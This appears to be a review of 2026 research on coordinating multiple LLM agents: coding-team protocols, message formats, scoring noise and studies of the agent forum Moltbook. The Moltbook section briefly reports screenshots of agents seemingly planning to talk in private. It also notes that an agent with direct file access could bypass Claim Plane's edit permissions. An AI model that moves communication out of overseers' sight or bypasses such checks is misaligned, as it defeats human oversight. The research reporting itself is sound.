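| Team with AECP | 0.521 | 0.68 | 12.9 | 10.1 |

In the third arrangement, workers can't see each other's unfinished code, and a manager merges their modules one by one, running tests along the way. The two approximate averages are calculated from AECP's reported gains of 28.2% over the free-form team and 8.5% over the team with an integrator.

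The free-form team did worse than one agent, which is the usual coordination gap. AECP scored 10.6% higher than the single agent, but it used 46% more tokens. It was also faster on average than either of the other teams. On NL2Repo with Opus 4.8, AECP also came first in a second harness.

The protocol did not make up for weak workers. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in every role, AECP scored 0.425 on NL2Repo. The score rose to 0.502 with Opus 4.8 as the leader, and to 0.680 with Opus 4.8 as both the leader and the workers.

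### Where one agent does as well

AECP had the best score, or tied for it, in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Opus 4.8 on Doc2Repo, where a single agent scored 0.71 and AECP 0.70. That difference could easily be chance, but three workers and a protocol brought no visible benefit there. With Sonnet 5 on the same benchmark, AECP scored 0.66 and a single agent 0.55.

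The size of the job also matters. NL2Repo classes its 104 tasks as easy, medium or hard by the length of the reference program. In a single run with Opus 4.6, one agent working alone did best on the 26 easy tasks and slightly better than AECP on the 46 medium ones. AECP did best on the 32 hard ones.

The researchers then used Opus 4.8 and let the leader choose the number of workers. It assigned 39 of the 104 tasks to a single worker. Those tasks scored 0.82 with one worker or three, but one worker took 6.7 minutes on average and three took 12.5. The leader asked for more than three workers on only three tasks.

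The single agent used fewer tokens than AECP, but the researchers argue that a higher token limit wouldn't have helped it, since it stopped before reaching its step limit in 97% of runs. That shows it wouldn't have taken more steps, but it could still have used more computation in other ways, such as reasoning for longer. When the researchers let Opus 4.8 reason for longer on NL2Repo, the single agent's score rose from 0.65 to 0.67, using 7.8 million tokens. AECP scored 0.68 with 10.1 million tokens without the longer reasoning, and its score rose to 0.69 with 14.3 million tokens when the longer reasoning was added.

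*Contract-Coding* (Lin, Zhao and Shi, 2026) reports similar results for a closely related system, in which agents write modules in parallel from a shared contract. If an agent changes a function without permission, the software makes it either undo the change or propose an amendment. On the largest task, a game of 15 to 25 files, the system succeeded in 47% of runs, compared with 30% for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Google's commercial Gemini Studio reached 63%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a single strong model's ability to read many files at once.

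### Format or enforcement?

Because AECP's main comparison changes message format and enforcement together, it can't tell us which one helps. The 28% gain might come from having to write interfaces down in fixed fields, from receiving findings at the right moment, from the stubs, or from the rejection of faulty code. (Removing free-form messages also blocked one route for malicious instructions from a compromised worker.)

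A third team could separate these effects. It would fill in the same records, but the harness would only pass them on. Chacón Sartori used a comparable design to separate the effect of a better specification from that of automatic conflict reports.

The researchers added AECP's two mechanisms one at a time, starting from the team with an integrator, but reported only the effect on token use. With Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo, a shared workspace and Knowledge Artifacts cut use from 12.31 million tokens to 9.17 million, and Contract Artifacts then cut it to 7.96 million. Most of the first saving came from less exploration and most of the second from less implementation work, which fits the two kinds of waste that AECP targets.

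This is decent evidence that contracts save work, because the second step changed nothing else. It is weaker evidence for the Knowledge Artifacts, since workers who share a workspace can also learn by reading each other's files. Neither step shows whether code quality changed.

Other tests suggest that a strict format helps little by itself. *CypherMAS* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents route messages through a network, compared free text with strict, tool-based messages. Free text gave better results for seven of eleven models and worse for the other four. In CooperBench's later tests, removing typed commands did no measurable harm.

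The evidence for enforcement is somewhat stronger. In the Relic experiment, the finished programs met fewer requirements once software stopped enforcing the agents' own rules. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes a clean way to test this on business agents. The test keeps the model and scenarios fixed and varies whether the rules are in the prompt, an external filter, or the harness, which replaces any invalid answer with one from an ordinary program.

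### Scheduling around declared edits

AECP rejects faulty code after a worker has written it. Other systems try to prevent the clash in the first place.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem. Each job declares its *scope* (the files it will change) and any interfaces it relies on. A planner then groups jobs whose scopes don't overlap so that they can run at the same time. It also orders the merges so that a changed interface goes in before the code that depends on it.

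The accompanying benchmark, NP-Bench, compares this planner with no coordination and with a system that warns agents about possible clashes. In nine simulated scenarios with scripted agents, the code combined cleanly in one case without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with the planner. The planner's result is close to guaranteed, since jobs with accurate, separate scopes can't edit the same file.

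The tests with real agents are more informative. One agent changed an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, while another wrote code to add up invoices. With Opus 4.8, the combined code worked in none of 15 runs without coordination, none of 15 with warnings, and all 15 with the planner. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the code worked in three of five runs with the planner and in none without it.

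But the planner told the second agent exactly how the field would change, while the warning said only that a teammate might be editing something. The content of the message may therefore explain the result more than the schedule does, and Muku acknowledges that the test doesn't separate the two. In the earlier Django experiment, a short, specific message prevented most failures without any scheduling.

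A person also wrote the scopes for NP-Bench. Nothing forced the agents to respect them, though in a separate test all five agents stayed out of the file they were told to avoid. The scope of a vaguely worded request would be harder for a planner to predict.

### Permission to edit

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) turns declared scopes into permissions. Before starting, an agent must list the code it will change and the code it may need to change. Software lets two agents work in parallel if their lists are compatible and otherwise makes one wait. Before an agent edits anything on its "may need" list, the software checks again. It blocks edits to code on neither list. This works only if all edits pass through the software, because an agent with direct access to the files could bypass it.

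A follow-up paper, also titled *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), tested the system three times on each of 30 pairs of features from CooperBench. A model wrote the claims in advance. The strict version treated everything on either list as a definite claim, while the flexible version let agents claim the uncertain parts as they worked.

| Arrangement | Solved, all runs | Solved, pairs labeled as conflicting | Solved, other pairs | Runs done one after the other |
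|---|---|---|---|---|
| In parallel, no claims | 23.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Strict claims | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 96.7% |
| Flexible claims | 22.2% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 40.0% |
| Always in turn | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 100% |

Strict claims more than doubled the success rate, but only by making the agents take turns in 87 of 90 runs. Always taking turns gave the same success rate at about a quarter of the estimated cost, because it didn't require predicting the edits. Claims are only worth using if they let harmless work go ahead in parallel, but the strict version delayed 42 of the 45 runs on pairs that had no conflict.

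The flexible version distinguished the two kinds of pair better, but it blocked an unlisted edit in 46 of 90 runs, which ended those runs. In 45 of the 46, the agent had claimed the right file but not the right lines. Nikolaev concludes that agents need a way to extend a claim when they discover more work. The 30 pairs come from only seven tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Notices and joint decisions

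Keeping agents out of each other's files doesn't prevent every clash. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clash observed on a server cluster. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of a program. Another was making a test copy of one of those services, and looked up which version to use just before the first agent repaired that service. The test copy therefore got the faulty version. The agents had changed different things, and both reported success.

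CoAgent lets agents keep working and notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected work. If two changes happen in the wrong order, the software undoes and reapplies them. On ten tasks designed to cause clashes, uncoordinated agents succeeded in 13% of trials. CoAgent came within 5% of the success rate of agents working in turn and was 1.4 times as fast. Locking shared items until an agent had finished gave almost no speedup (1.04 times).

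This relies more on the model's judgment than AECP does, because an agent has to judge each notice correctly. A fairly cheap model misjudged whether a notice was relevant in 5% of trials. Unlike the vague warnings in NP-Bench, though, the notices describe changes that have already happened.

In *CoAct*, agents search and reason separately and post short notes to a shared memory, but they must decide together before any of them changes their shared surroundings. If Ana and Ben each had an agent that followed this rule, neither agent could buy train tickets until the two had agreed which one would buy them. In mathematics, web research, financial analysis and user assistance, CoAct did better than both a single agent and a team that exchanged unstructured messages. Adding agents or using a more capable model did not always improve the results.

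### Exchanges that cannot deadlock

A developer can also define the whole exchange before it starts. A *message sequence chart* is a diagram with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), Bollig, Függer and Nowak base a programming language on these charts. The developer writes one program for the entire exchange, and software derives a separate program for each agent, a step called *projection*.

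Projection has to deal with choices that only one agent can see. In one example, a planner may send its plan to a reviewer or skip the review. A third agent, the orchestrator, combines the final result with any comments from the reviewer. If no comments have arrived, the orchestrator can't tell whether they are late or will never come. The projected programs therefore include an extra message in which the planner tells the others its choice.

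Bollig and colleagues proved that the resulting programs never deadlock, meaning that a run can always continue to the end from any point it has reached. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee holds whatever the models write, because their output fills in the content of messages but doesn't determine who waits for whom.

The guarantee covers only the exchange of messages. It assumes that every loop ends, and it doesn't ensure that a model will respond or that the computer will give each agent time to run. An agent that waits forever for a locked file during one of its own steps would still block every agent that needs its answer. The proof also doesn't show that the answers are right.

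In a small test, the researchers asked models to write the exchange themselves, dividing a short calculation among three calculator agents. They specified that the whole result should be 0 if the calculation involved dividing by zero. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid program on the first attempt in all ten runs, and every program ran to the end, but only six gave the correct result. The other four applied the rule only to the division and returned −10.

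## Comparing channels, message formats and speaking orders

AECP changes the format of messages, their timing and the handling of faulty code all at once. Other experiments come closer to changing one part at a time. In these, a message channel helped most with jobs that several agents had to do together. Fixed message formats usually made messages much shorter but raised scores only a little, except when combined with a voting procedure. Agents that worked in a fixed order, each reading what the others had finished, did better than agents assigned roles by a coordinator. But many of the reported gains from coordination are no larger than the differences that chance can produce between equivalent systems.

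### Removing the channel from a long game

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* uses a survival game called ALEM. A forager, a miner and a warrior explore nine levels, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters for up to 10,000 steps. On the hard setting, an agent that tries a job reserved for another role succeeds 10% of the time.

Some jobs need more than one agent. Two or three agents may have to mine the same block in the same step, or one may start a job that another has to finish within a few steps. The game changes the location and type of these jobs every episode, so agents can't rely on a memorized routine.

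At each step, an agent can broadcast a free-form message of up to 400 characters. The researchers removed this broadcast, and separately removed the agents' private notes and their reasoning. The scores are percentages of the maximum reward on the hard setting. The coordination score covers jobs that agents do together, and general progress covers everything else, such as making a tool or reaching a new level.

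| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro: coordination | Gemini 3.1 Pro: general progress | Gemma 4 31B: coordination | Gemma 4 31B: general progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Little or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell by 70% and Gemma's by 57%, while general progress changed little. An agent can chop wood without communicating, but it is hard to get two others to strike the same rock at the same moment without messages.

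Gemini also seems to have used the channel better. Based on labels assigned by a model, 36% of Gemini's messages were about timing, compared with 22% of Gemma's. Gemini also told teammates what to do more often (41% compared with 31%).

The silent agents could still see their teammates' positions and health, and they could probably still use the game's own command to request materials. The drop therefore measures the value of free-form messages, not of all communication.

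Being able to send messages also helped little when agents didn't know what to coordinate. In another test, Gemma could send messages and had a full guide to the basic game, but it had no rules for joint jobs and no cues showing which targets needed several agents. It scored 0.7 on coordination, compared with 3.8 when it had the rules and cues but couldn't send messages.

The channel did not make every capable model cooperate, either. GPT-5.4 scored 11.8% on general progress in the hard setting, second to Gemini, but only 4.2% on coordination. On average, models scored 3.3 points lower on coordination in mixed teams than in teams of identical copies. The researchers suggest that the models in mixed teams may have followed different communication conventions or planned over different lengths of time.

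### Human and AI groups with and without messages

People may depend on a communication channel less than AI agents do. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón et al., 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in the same game, each with and without communication.

The players pick apples from six trees. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left on the tree, and a tree disappears if someone takes its last apple. Each player's goal is to collect as many apples as possible, which gives it a reason to pick too many. A program that picks constantly also depletes the trees. In each of nine scenarios, the researchers also removed apples at random one, two or three times, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of removing each apple. They spared any tree that had only one apple left.

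The resilience score combines the number of apples and trees, how equal the players' shares were, and how long players waited between apples. A score of 1 means a group did as well as a shared baseline without these losses.

People scored higher than the AI groups overall, and talking helped people only modestly. Without messages, the AI groups did much worse as the losses became more severe. Messages improved their scores at every level of disruption, and the scores then fell sharply only when the losses were both frequent and large. Even with messages, the AI groups tended to use up all the apples by the end of a game, which people usually avoided.

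People already did well in silence, so they had less to gain from talking, and the small benefit they got doesn't show that talking is useless to them. Their ability to hold back from taking the last apple may have helped them in some of the ways that messages helped the AI groups.

Every message had one of six labels, which resemble KQML's performatives: information, a question, the sender's own plan, a proposal for the group, an agreement, or a comment on an agreement. Both people and AI agents mostly shared information and made few proposals or agreements, even though both had their own labels. The study had no groups with unlabeled messages, so it can't show whether the labels helped.

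The comparison between people and AI is less controlled than the comparison between play with and without messages. People saw the game on a screen and spoke for up to ten seconds at a time, while GPT-4 read descriptions of the game and wrote up to 50 words. GPT-4 is also far behind current models.

### Adding memory, routing and a message protocol

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a message protocol on three tasks in which each agent sees only part of the situation. In the first, two agents answer a question whose evidence is split between them. In the second, five agents look for a 20-minute meeting slot without revealing their full calendars. In the third, four or more agents collect wood, sand and stone on a map and carry them to warehouses.

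The protocol is different for each task:

| Task | Without the protocol | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The agents talk freely | A message has one to four lines, and each line is a question, a response or a final answer |
| Meetings | The agents negotiate in ordinary language | The agents first name broad periods such as "Day 1 morning", then propose exact slots, then vote 1 or 0 on each slot |
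| Collecting | An agent writes a free-form message to one teammate | Software fills in the sender's position, load, goal and next action, and adds a relevant observation; the agent writes one short sentence |

Chu and colleagues added the protocol last. In the meeting task, they first gave the agents a memory that tracked proposed and rejected slots and listed each agent's own free times. In the collecting task, they gave the agents a memory of places the agents had seen or heard about, and then added *routing*, which determined who received a message. One version of routing picked a teammate at random. In the selective version, the agent decided whether a message was worth sending and to whom.

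The next table compares each task's fullest setup with and without the protocol to isolate the protocol's effect. For collecting, both setups use selective routing. Question scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, meeting scores give the percentage of cases in which the agents found a slot that suited everyone, and collecting scores compare what the agents collected with what a planning program that can see the whole map collected. Token counts include only the text that agents sent each other.

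| Model | Questions: score | Questions: tokens | Meetings: score | Meetings: tokens | Collecting: score | Collecting: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1 → 33.5 | 1,261 → 530 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5-nano | 43.4 → 49.7 | 567 → 155 | 2 → 42 | 1,763 → 2,942 | 59.0 → 60.7 | 3,916 → 2,105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50.9 → 55.5 | 589 → 324 | 36.5 → 62.5 | 1,805 → 933 | 28.6 → 30.4 | 1,984 → 1,592 |
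| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.4 → 55.2 | 716 → 208 | 38 → 63 | 572 → 905 | 59.0 → 60.1 | 2,527 → 1,857 |
| Qwen-Plus | 55.8 → 59.2 | 382 → 161 | 40 → 63.5 | 1,168 → 1,044 | 59.8 → 62.1 | 3,548 → 2,167 |

On the question tasks, the protocol cut the amount of text by 45% to 73% and raised scores by 1 to 7 points. It helped the weakest models most. On the meeting tasks, it raised the success rate by 23.5 to 40 points, but two of the four models sent more text in total.

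In the collecting task, memory and the choice of when and to whom to send messages raised scores more than the protocol, which set the messages' form. Memory alone added 2 to 32 points. Compared with memory alone, sending messages to random teammates changed scores by −0.2 to 4.1 points, while sending them selectively added 2.9 to 8.8 points. The protocol added another 1.1 to 2.3 points.

Shorter messages also didn't always save much computation, because a model may write a lot of text while deciding whether to send a message and what to include. When that text is counted, the protocol reduced DeepSeek's total in the collecting task only from 4,086 tokens to 4,063, while GPT-5-nano's fell from 10,016 to 3,587.

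### How cleanly MASBench tests the format

MASBench comes closer than AECP to testing the message format by itself, but its protocols change other things too.

The question task gives the cleanest comparison of the three, because the same two agents take turns with the same evidence in both conditions. One example asks which of two fictional writers has won more prizes. Alice's documents show three prizes for Vance, and Bob's show four for Calder. In free conversation, Alice found no prizes for Calder in her documents, answered "Vance" and ended the run before Bob had spoken. With the protocol, Alice asked about Calder's prizes, Bob listed them, and Alice answered correctly.

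The separate line for questions may have encouraged Alice to ask one. But the protocol prompt also told the agents to think step by step about what was still missing. Chu and colleagues also describe a version of the prompt that required the first message to include a question and banned it from giving a final answer. Such a rule could prevent Alice's mistake even if the agents wrote in ordinary prose.

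The token savings have a similar problem, because some of them may come from keeping an agent's reasoning private. In free conversation, the partner receives everything the agent writes, including any reasoning, whereas under the protocol it receives only a marked block.

The meeting protocol changes the order of exchange as well as the format. In one case without it, four agents voted for a slot that suited everyone, but the fifth replied only with the day and time. The agent keeping track of the votes didn't count this as a yes, and the group ran out of rounds. With the protocol, all five voted 1 for the same slot in the third round. A fixed field for votes clearly helped, but the separate proposal stage and the detailed instructions for checking a slot against a calendar may have helped too.

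In the collecting task, software writes part of each message and rejects unsupported claims, such as invented coordinates. The protocol therefore also affects the messages' content and accuracy.

A fairer test of format would give two groups of agents the same instructions, stages and facts, and have one group write prose and the other fill in fields. *CypherMAS*, the benchmark on which free text helped seven of eleven models, comes closer to this and shows that the effect of format depends heavily on the model. When agents had to pass messages along a chain, Qwen3.6-27B made 549 model calls with strict messages and 1,156 with free text, partly because wordy requests led to more rounds of confirmation. The difference was reversed for GLM-5.2, which made 1,248 calls with strict messages and 573 with free text.

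Message format can also affect how much agents gain from better prompts. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) compares free-form messages with two templates. In the looser one, agents describe their status, evidence, confidence and next step in their own words. In the stricter one, they choose from fixed options. Automatic prompt improvement raised scores by 2.4 points with the looser template and 4.3 with the stricter one, and helped least with free-form messages. These gains don't show which format gave the best final score.

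In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), one-word messages made the behavior of several small models in a strategic game more stable, often in the same situations where short sentences did. The one-word messages had no effect on one model that was already stable.

Even with a good format, the recipient can misuse a message. Chu and Shen separate three requirements: the format must be able to carry the necessary information, the sender must choose to include it, and the recipient must act on it correctly. One MASBench agent failed at the third. A teammate had said that a warehouse had room for sand, but when the agent arrived, its own display showed that the warehouse could take no more. The agent decided that the display was out of date, trusted the teammate and wasted its move.

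### A fixed order or a coordinator

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared four ways of organizing a group of agents, using invented business problems such as planning a company's move to a new security system. The four ways differ mainly in what an agent knows when it chooses or receives its role.

| Scheme | How the agents work | Pilot score | Main test score |
|---|---|---|---|
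| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others then work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Fixed order | Each agent reads the finished work of those before it, then picks a role or sits out | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Announcements | All agents announce a role at once, then all make a final choice | 0.510 | – |
| Shared history | All agents choose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

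The pilot used eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, and the main test used 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. Dochkina repeated the main comparison with two other models. The fixed order scored 0.829 against 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2, and 0.800 against 0.713 with GLM-5.

An AI judge, GPT-5.4 in the main test, gave each solution one to four points for each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The quality score is the total divided by 16, so scores of 0.875 and 0.767 correspond to averages of 14 and about 12.3 points. The fixed order therefore gained a little under two points.

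No human checked these ratings. Dochkina notes that AI judges may favor longer answers, which could raise the scores of a scheme where each agent builds on a growing body of text. The smallest groups had four agents, so the results don't show whether any of the schemes would beat a single agent.

### The case for minimal structure

Dochkina argues that designers should fix the order of work and leave the roles to the agents. An agent that sees what others have finished can fill a gap, as a sports team in a draft chooses a player after seeing the earlier picks. A coordinator has to guess in advance what the task will need. Agents may change their announced intentions, and the history of earlier tasks may not apply to the current one. One round of announcements also did little to help agents in the dining philosophers problem.

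Language models can also change roles without extra training, whereas a person may need months of it. On this view, giving an agent a permanent role copies a human limitation that the agent doesn't have. In the fixed-order groups, Claude agents also chose to sit out 8.6% of the time when they judged that they had little to add.

However, the comparison with the coordinator doesn't isolate the effect of letting agents choose their roles, because agents in the fixed order also read each other's finished work, and the coordinator's agents did neither. A separate test with eight agents compared free and assigned roles and found a much smaller effect. Free roles raised Claude's score from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that weaker models need more structure.

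But GLM-5 did better in the fixed order, where it also chose its own roles, than under a coordinator. This suggests most of the advantage comes from reading other agents' finished work, which also helped ParallACT's coding agents when they took turns. A direct test would have a coordinator assign the roles and then let the agents work one after another.

The fixed order is slow because agents take turns. Dochkina proposes letting small batches of agents work in parallel, with each batch reading the work of earlier ones, but has not tested this.

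### How much scores differ by chance

*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* measures how far apart two systems can score when they do not differ in coordination. The experiment used 100 tasks from a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a shop's customers. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the agent and the customer, and software checked whether the shop's records ended up correct.

Each system attempted every task twice. After a failed first attempt, it saved the agent's last three actions as a warning for the second. One system put a summary of the warnings in the agent's prompt. Another inserted a warning when the agent repeated a saved action. The third gave no warnings. On the first attempt, no warnings had been saved yet, so all three should have performed about equally.

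The method is *paired*, like the statistical test in ParallACT, so only tasks that exactly one of the two systems solved affect the gap:

(tasks only system A solved − tasks only system B solved) / all tasks

In the first run of 100 tasks, the system without warnings solved 21 that the system with inserted warnings failed, and it failed 11 that the other solved. Its success rate was therefore 10 percentage points higher. The researchers then repeated the whole experiment.

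| Comparison on first attempts | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings minus inserted warnings | +10 | 0 |
| Summary minus no warnings | +8 | −3 |
| Summary minus inserted warnings | +18 | −3 |

The gaps ranged from −3 to +18 points. The largest looked convincing after the first run, with a *p*-value of 0.012 after correction for three comparisons, but it disappeared in the second run. If the researchers had stopped after one run, they could have reported an 18-point difference that had nothing to do with coordination.

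Two runs with identical settings can produce different conversations. The model's answers vary slightly even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, and one different sentence from the simulated customer can change the rest of the conversation.

Sample size also matters. In the 10-point comparison, the two systems had different results on 32 tasks. If a fair coin had decided each of these, the gap would have a standard deviation of √32, or about 5.7 tasks, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to 11 points either way. With 1,000 tasks and the same share of differing results, that range would shrink to about 3.5 points either way. The researchers estimate that a paired test needs about 250 tasks to reliably detect a true 10-point gain and about 1,000 to detect a 5-point gain.

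They also compared their results with ten gains reported in eight recent papers on coordination and found that seven were smaller than 12 points. They chose 12 because it was the upper end of the 95% interval for their cleanest comparison, no warnings versus inserted warnings, with both runs pooled.

This comparison doesn't show that seven of the ten designs are ineffective. The papers used other models, tasks and scores, and a small gain can be reliable if a study has enough tasks. Noise also varied within the researchers' own tests, from gaps near zero on 30 airline tasks to gaps of up to 20 points on 30 shop tasks with a larger model. They present the comparison as a reason for others to measure their own noise.

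### Which differences are large enough

Twelve points is therefore not a universal threshold, and each result needs to be judged against its own sample size and variation.

Removing messages probably did lower ALEM's coordination scores. Without messages, Gemini scored 5.3, well below its 95% interval of 13.5–21.5 with messages, and Gemma scored 3.8, well below its interval of 6.9–10.9. The changes in general progress are within the normal variation, so they don't show that messages helped or hurt there.

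Chance is also unlikely to explain MASBench's meeting results. With 200 cases, it could easily produce a gap of up to about 10 points, but the protocol added at least 23.5 points for every model. The gains on questions are much less certain for any single model, although all five improved. In the collecting task, gains of one or two points are too small to rely on, especially since Chu and colleagues kept no record of how much the scores varied between runs. The large reductions in message length on questions are much harder to attribute to chance.

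Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues found that messages helped the AI groups at every level of disruption, so the benefit is probably real. But the agents carried memories from one scenario to the next, which means the nine scenarios weren't independent tests. The effect on people was too small to be sure of.

The advantage of Dochkina's fixed order over a coordinator is unlikely to be chance, since it appeared with three models at *p* < 0.001 each. But the AI judge may simply favor the kind of answer that the fixed order produces. Repeating the test with the same judge would reduce random error further but wouldn't detect this bias. Checking for it would require people to rate the answers without knowing which scheme produced them.

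## Moltbook, a large network of AI agents

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that works like Reddit and opened on January 28, 2026. The experiments described so far gave a fairly small number of agents a set task, whereas Moltbook lets a very large number of agents talk without one. Officially, only AI agents may take part, and humans can only read. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on posts and on other comments, and vote them up or down.

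Researchers have since analyzed millions of these messages. They mostly agree that the agents rarely held conversations, but disagree about whether the agents influenced each other, formed norms or depended on a few central accounts.

### How agents post

Moltbook's agents mostly run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works continuously on its owner's computer. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how such an agent joins and posts:

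1. The owner installs a *skill*, a text file that explains how to use Moltbook.
2. The agent registers through Moltbook's application programming interface (API), a set of commands that programs can send to the site. The owner confirms this by email and with a post on X.
3. The agent adds Moltbook to its *heartbeat*, a list of chores that OpenClaw repeats on a schedule.
4. At each check, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it. It reads the feed, may comment on something, and may write a post, which it sends through the API.

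A post has no particular recipient. Whether another agent reads it depends on what the feed shows when that agent next checks.

### Size and sale to Meta

Meta confirmed on March 10, 2026, that it had bought Moltbook. The founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research group. Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents by then, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*.

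Far fewer agents were active than were registered. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 184,909 that had posted or commented by October 6. They also cite the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all of them to only one agent each. The counts come from different dates, and one person can have several X accounts, so the number of owners is unclear.

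### How much humans steered the agents

In Moltbook's first few days, people shared screenshots of agents that seemed to found a religion, discuss their own consciousness and plan to talk in private. But humans could influence what agents posted. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Owners can also tell an agent to post something specific. At first, outsiders could post as someone else's agent, because Moltbook had left its database, including the agents' access keys, exposed. The site went offline for about 44 hours and reset the keys.

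*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how common human steering was. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner may prompt it at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Regular gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give about 0.2, and irregular gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give about 1.4.

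Of 9,838 authors with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were unclear. None of the six viral topics Li traced started with a clearly autonomous agent.

The shutdown partly supported this method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that returned in the first six hours, well above their overall share. But irregular timing doesn't prove that a human was involved. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-term agents acted at irregular intervals, in bursts far too fast for a person to direct. On February 5, during Li's two-week study, Moltbook also shortened its recommended interval from four hours to 30 minutes, which could make a fully automatic agent look irregular.

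De Marzo and colleagues think humans can't have controlled most individual messages, because there were too many. But owners could still have prompted the few posts that became famous.

### Patterns that resemble a human forum

De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments over eight months. They excluded the 0.8% of posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of the stored comments.

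The remaining activity resembled activity on Reddit and Twitter. A few posts and communities received most of the attention, and interest in a post faded about as quickly as it does on those sites. A ten-hour-old post received new comments at roughly a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post.

On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it got only about six times as many. Upvotes there grew in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.79. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including a larger share of downvotes in long discussions, but don't know the cause.

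Patterns like these don't require agents to coordinate. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied a public wiki that AI agents had edited, where activity was also concentrated on a few pages. It reproduced this with a model in which each newcomer either creates a page or picks one at random from the last 100 edits. A recently edited page is easier to find, so it attracts more edits.

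### Few conversations

Zerhoudi and colleagues analyzed 1.31 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Nearly 60% of posts received no comments. Among threads with comments, 85.6% had no replies to any comment, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own thread.

Agents also rarely commented on the posts of agents who had commented on theirs, doing so in only 3.3% of cases. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate of 2.9% among 148,000 agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with 22% on Twitter and 30–60% in other online communities, but the comparison is rough because the Twitter figure measures mutual follows rather than comments.

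The share of threads without replies is probably somewhat too high, because the crawler missed some of the deeper comments. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments had no replies to comments, but the longest chain in these discussions typically had only three levels. Larger discussions had more direct comments on the post, but their chains were hardly longer.

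### Influence from votes and comments

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents learn from each other without replying, using 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments from before February 9. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, identified the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the high-scoring ones. The results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so votes had no detectable effect on what agents wrote about. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more similar to it, either.

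Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to upvotes. Among agents with the highest karma, a running total of approval, about 60% of posts came after the agent's most upvoted one. Of 9,214 agents, 71% strayed further from their self-descriptions after their most upvoted post.

Neither result shows that upvotes caused the change. For agents with typical karma, only about 35% of posts came after the most upvoted one, the opposite of what we would expect if agents generally responded to rewards. Feng and colleagues also found that agents drifted away from their self-descriptions during their first week regardless of votes. The test with shuffled scores is better evidence about content, though it doesn't rule out an effect on how often agents post.

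### When Moltbook changed its instructions

Moltbook's own instructions had clearer effects. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to compare activity before and after each change.

| Date | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| February 8 | Limits on posts, comments and new communities in an agent's first 24 hours | Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
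| February 14 | A ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share only from 40.5% to 35.7% |
| About March 1 | A new checklist: answer replies first, upvote what you enjoy, and don't post just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day; authors took part in 12.7% of their threads, compared with 13.1% before |

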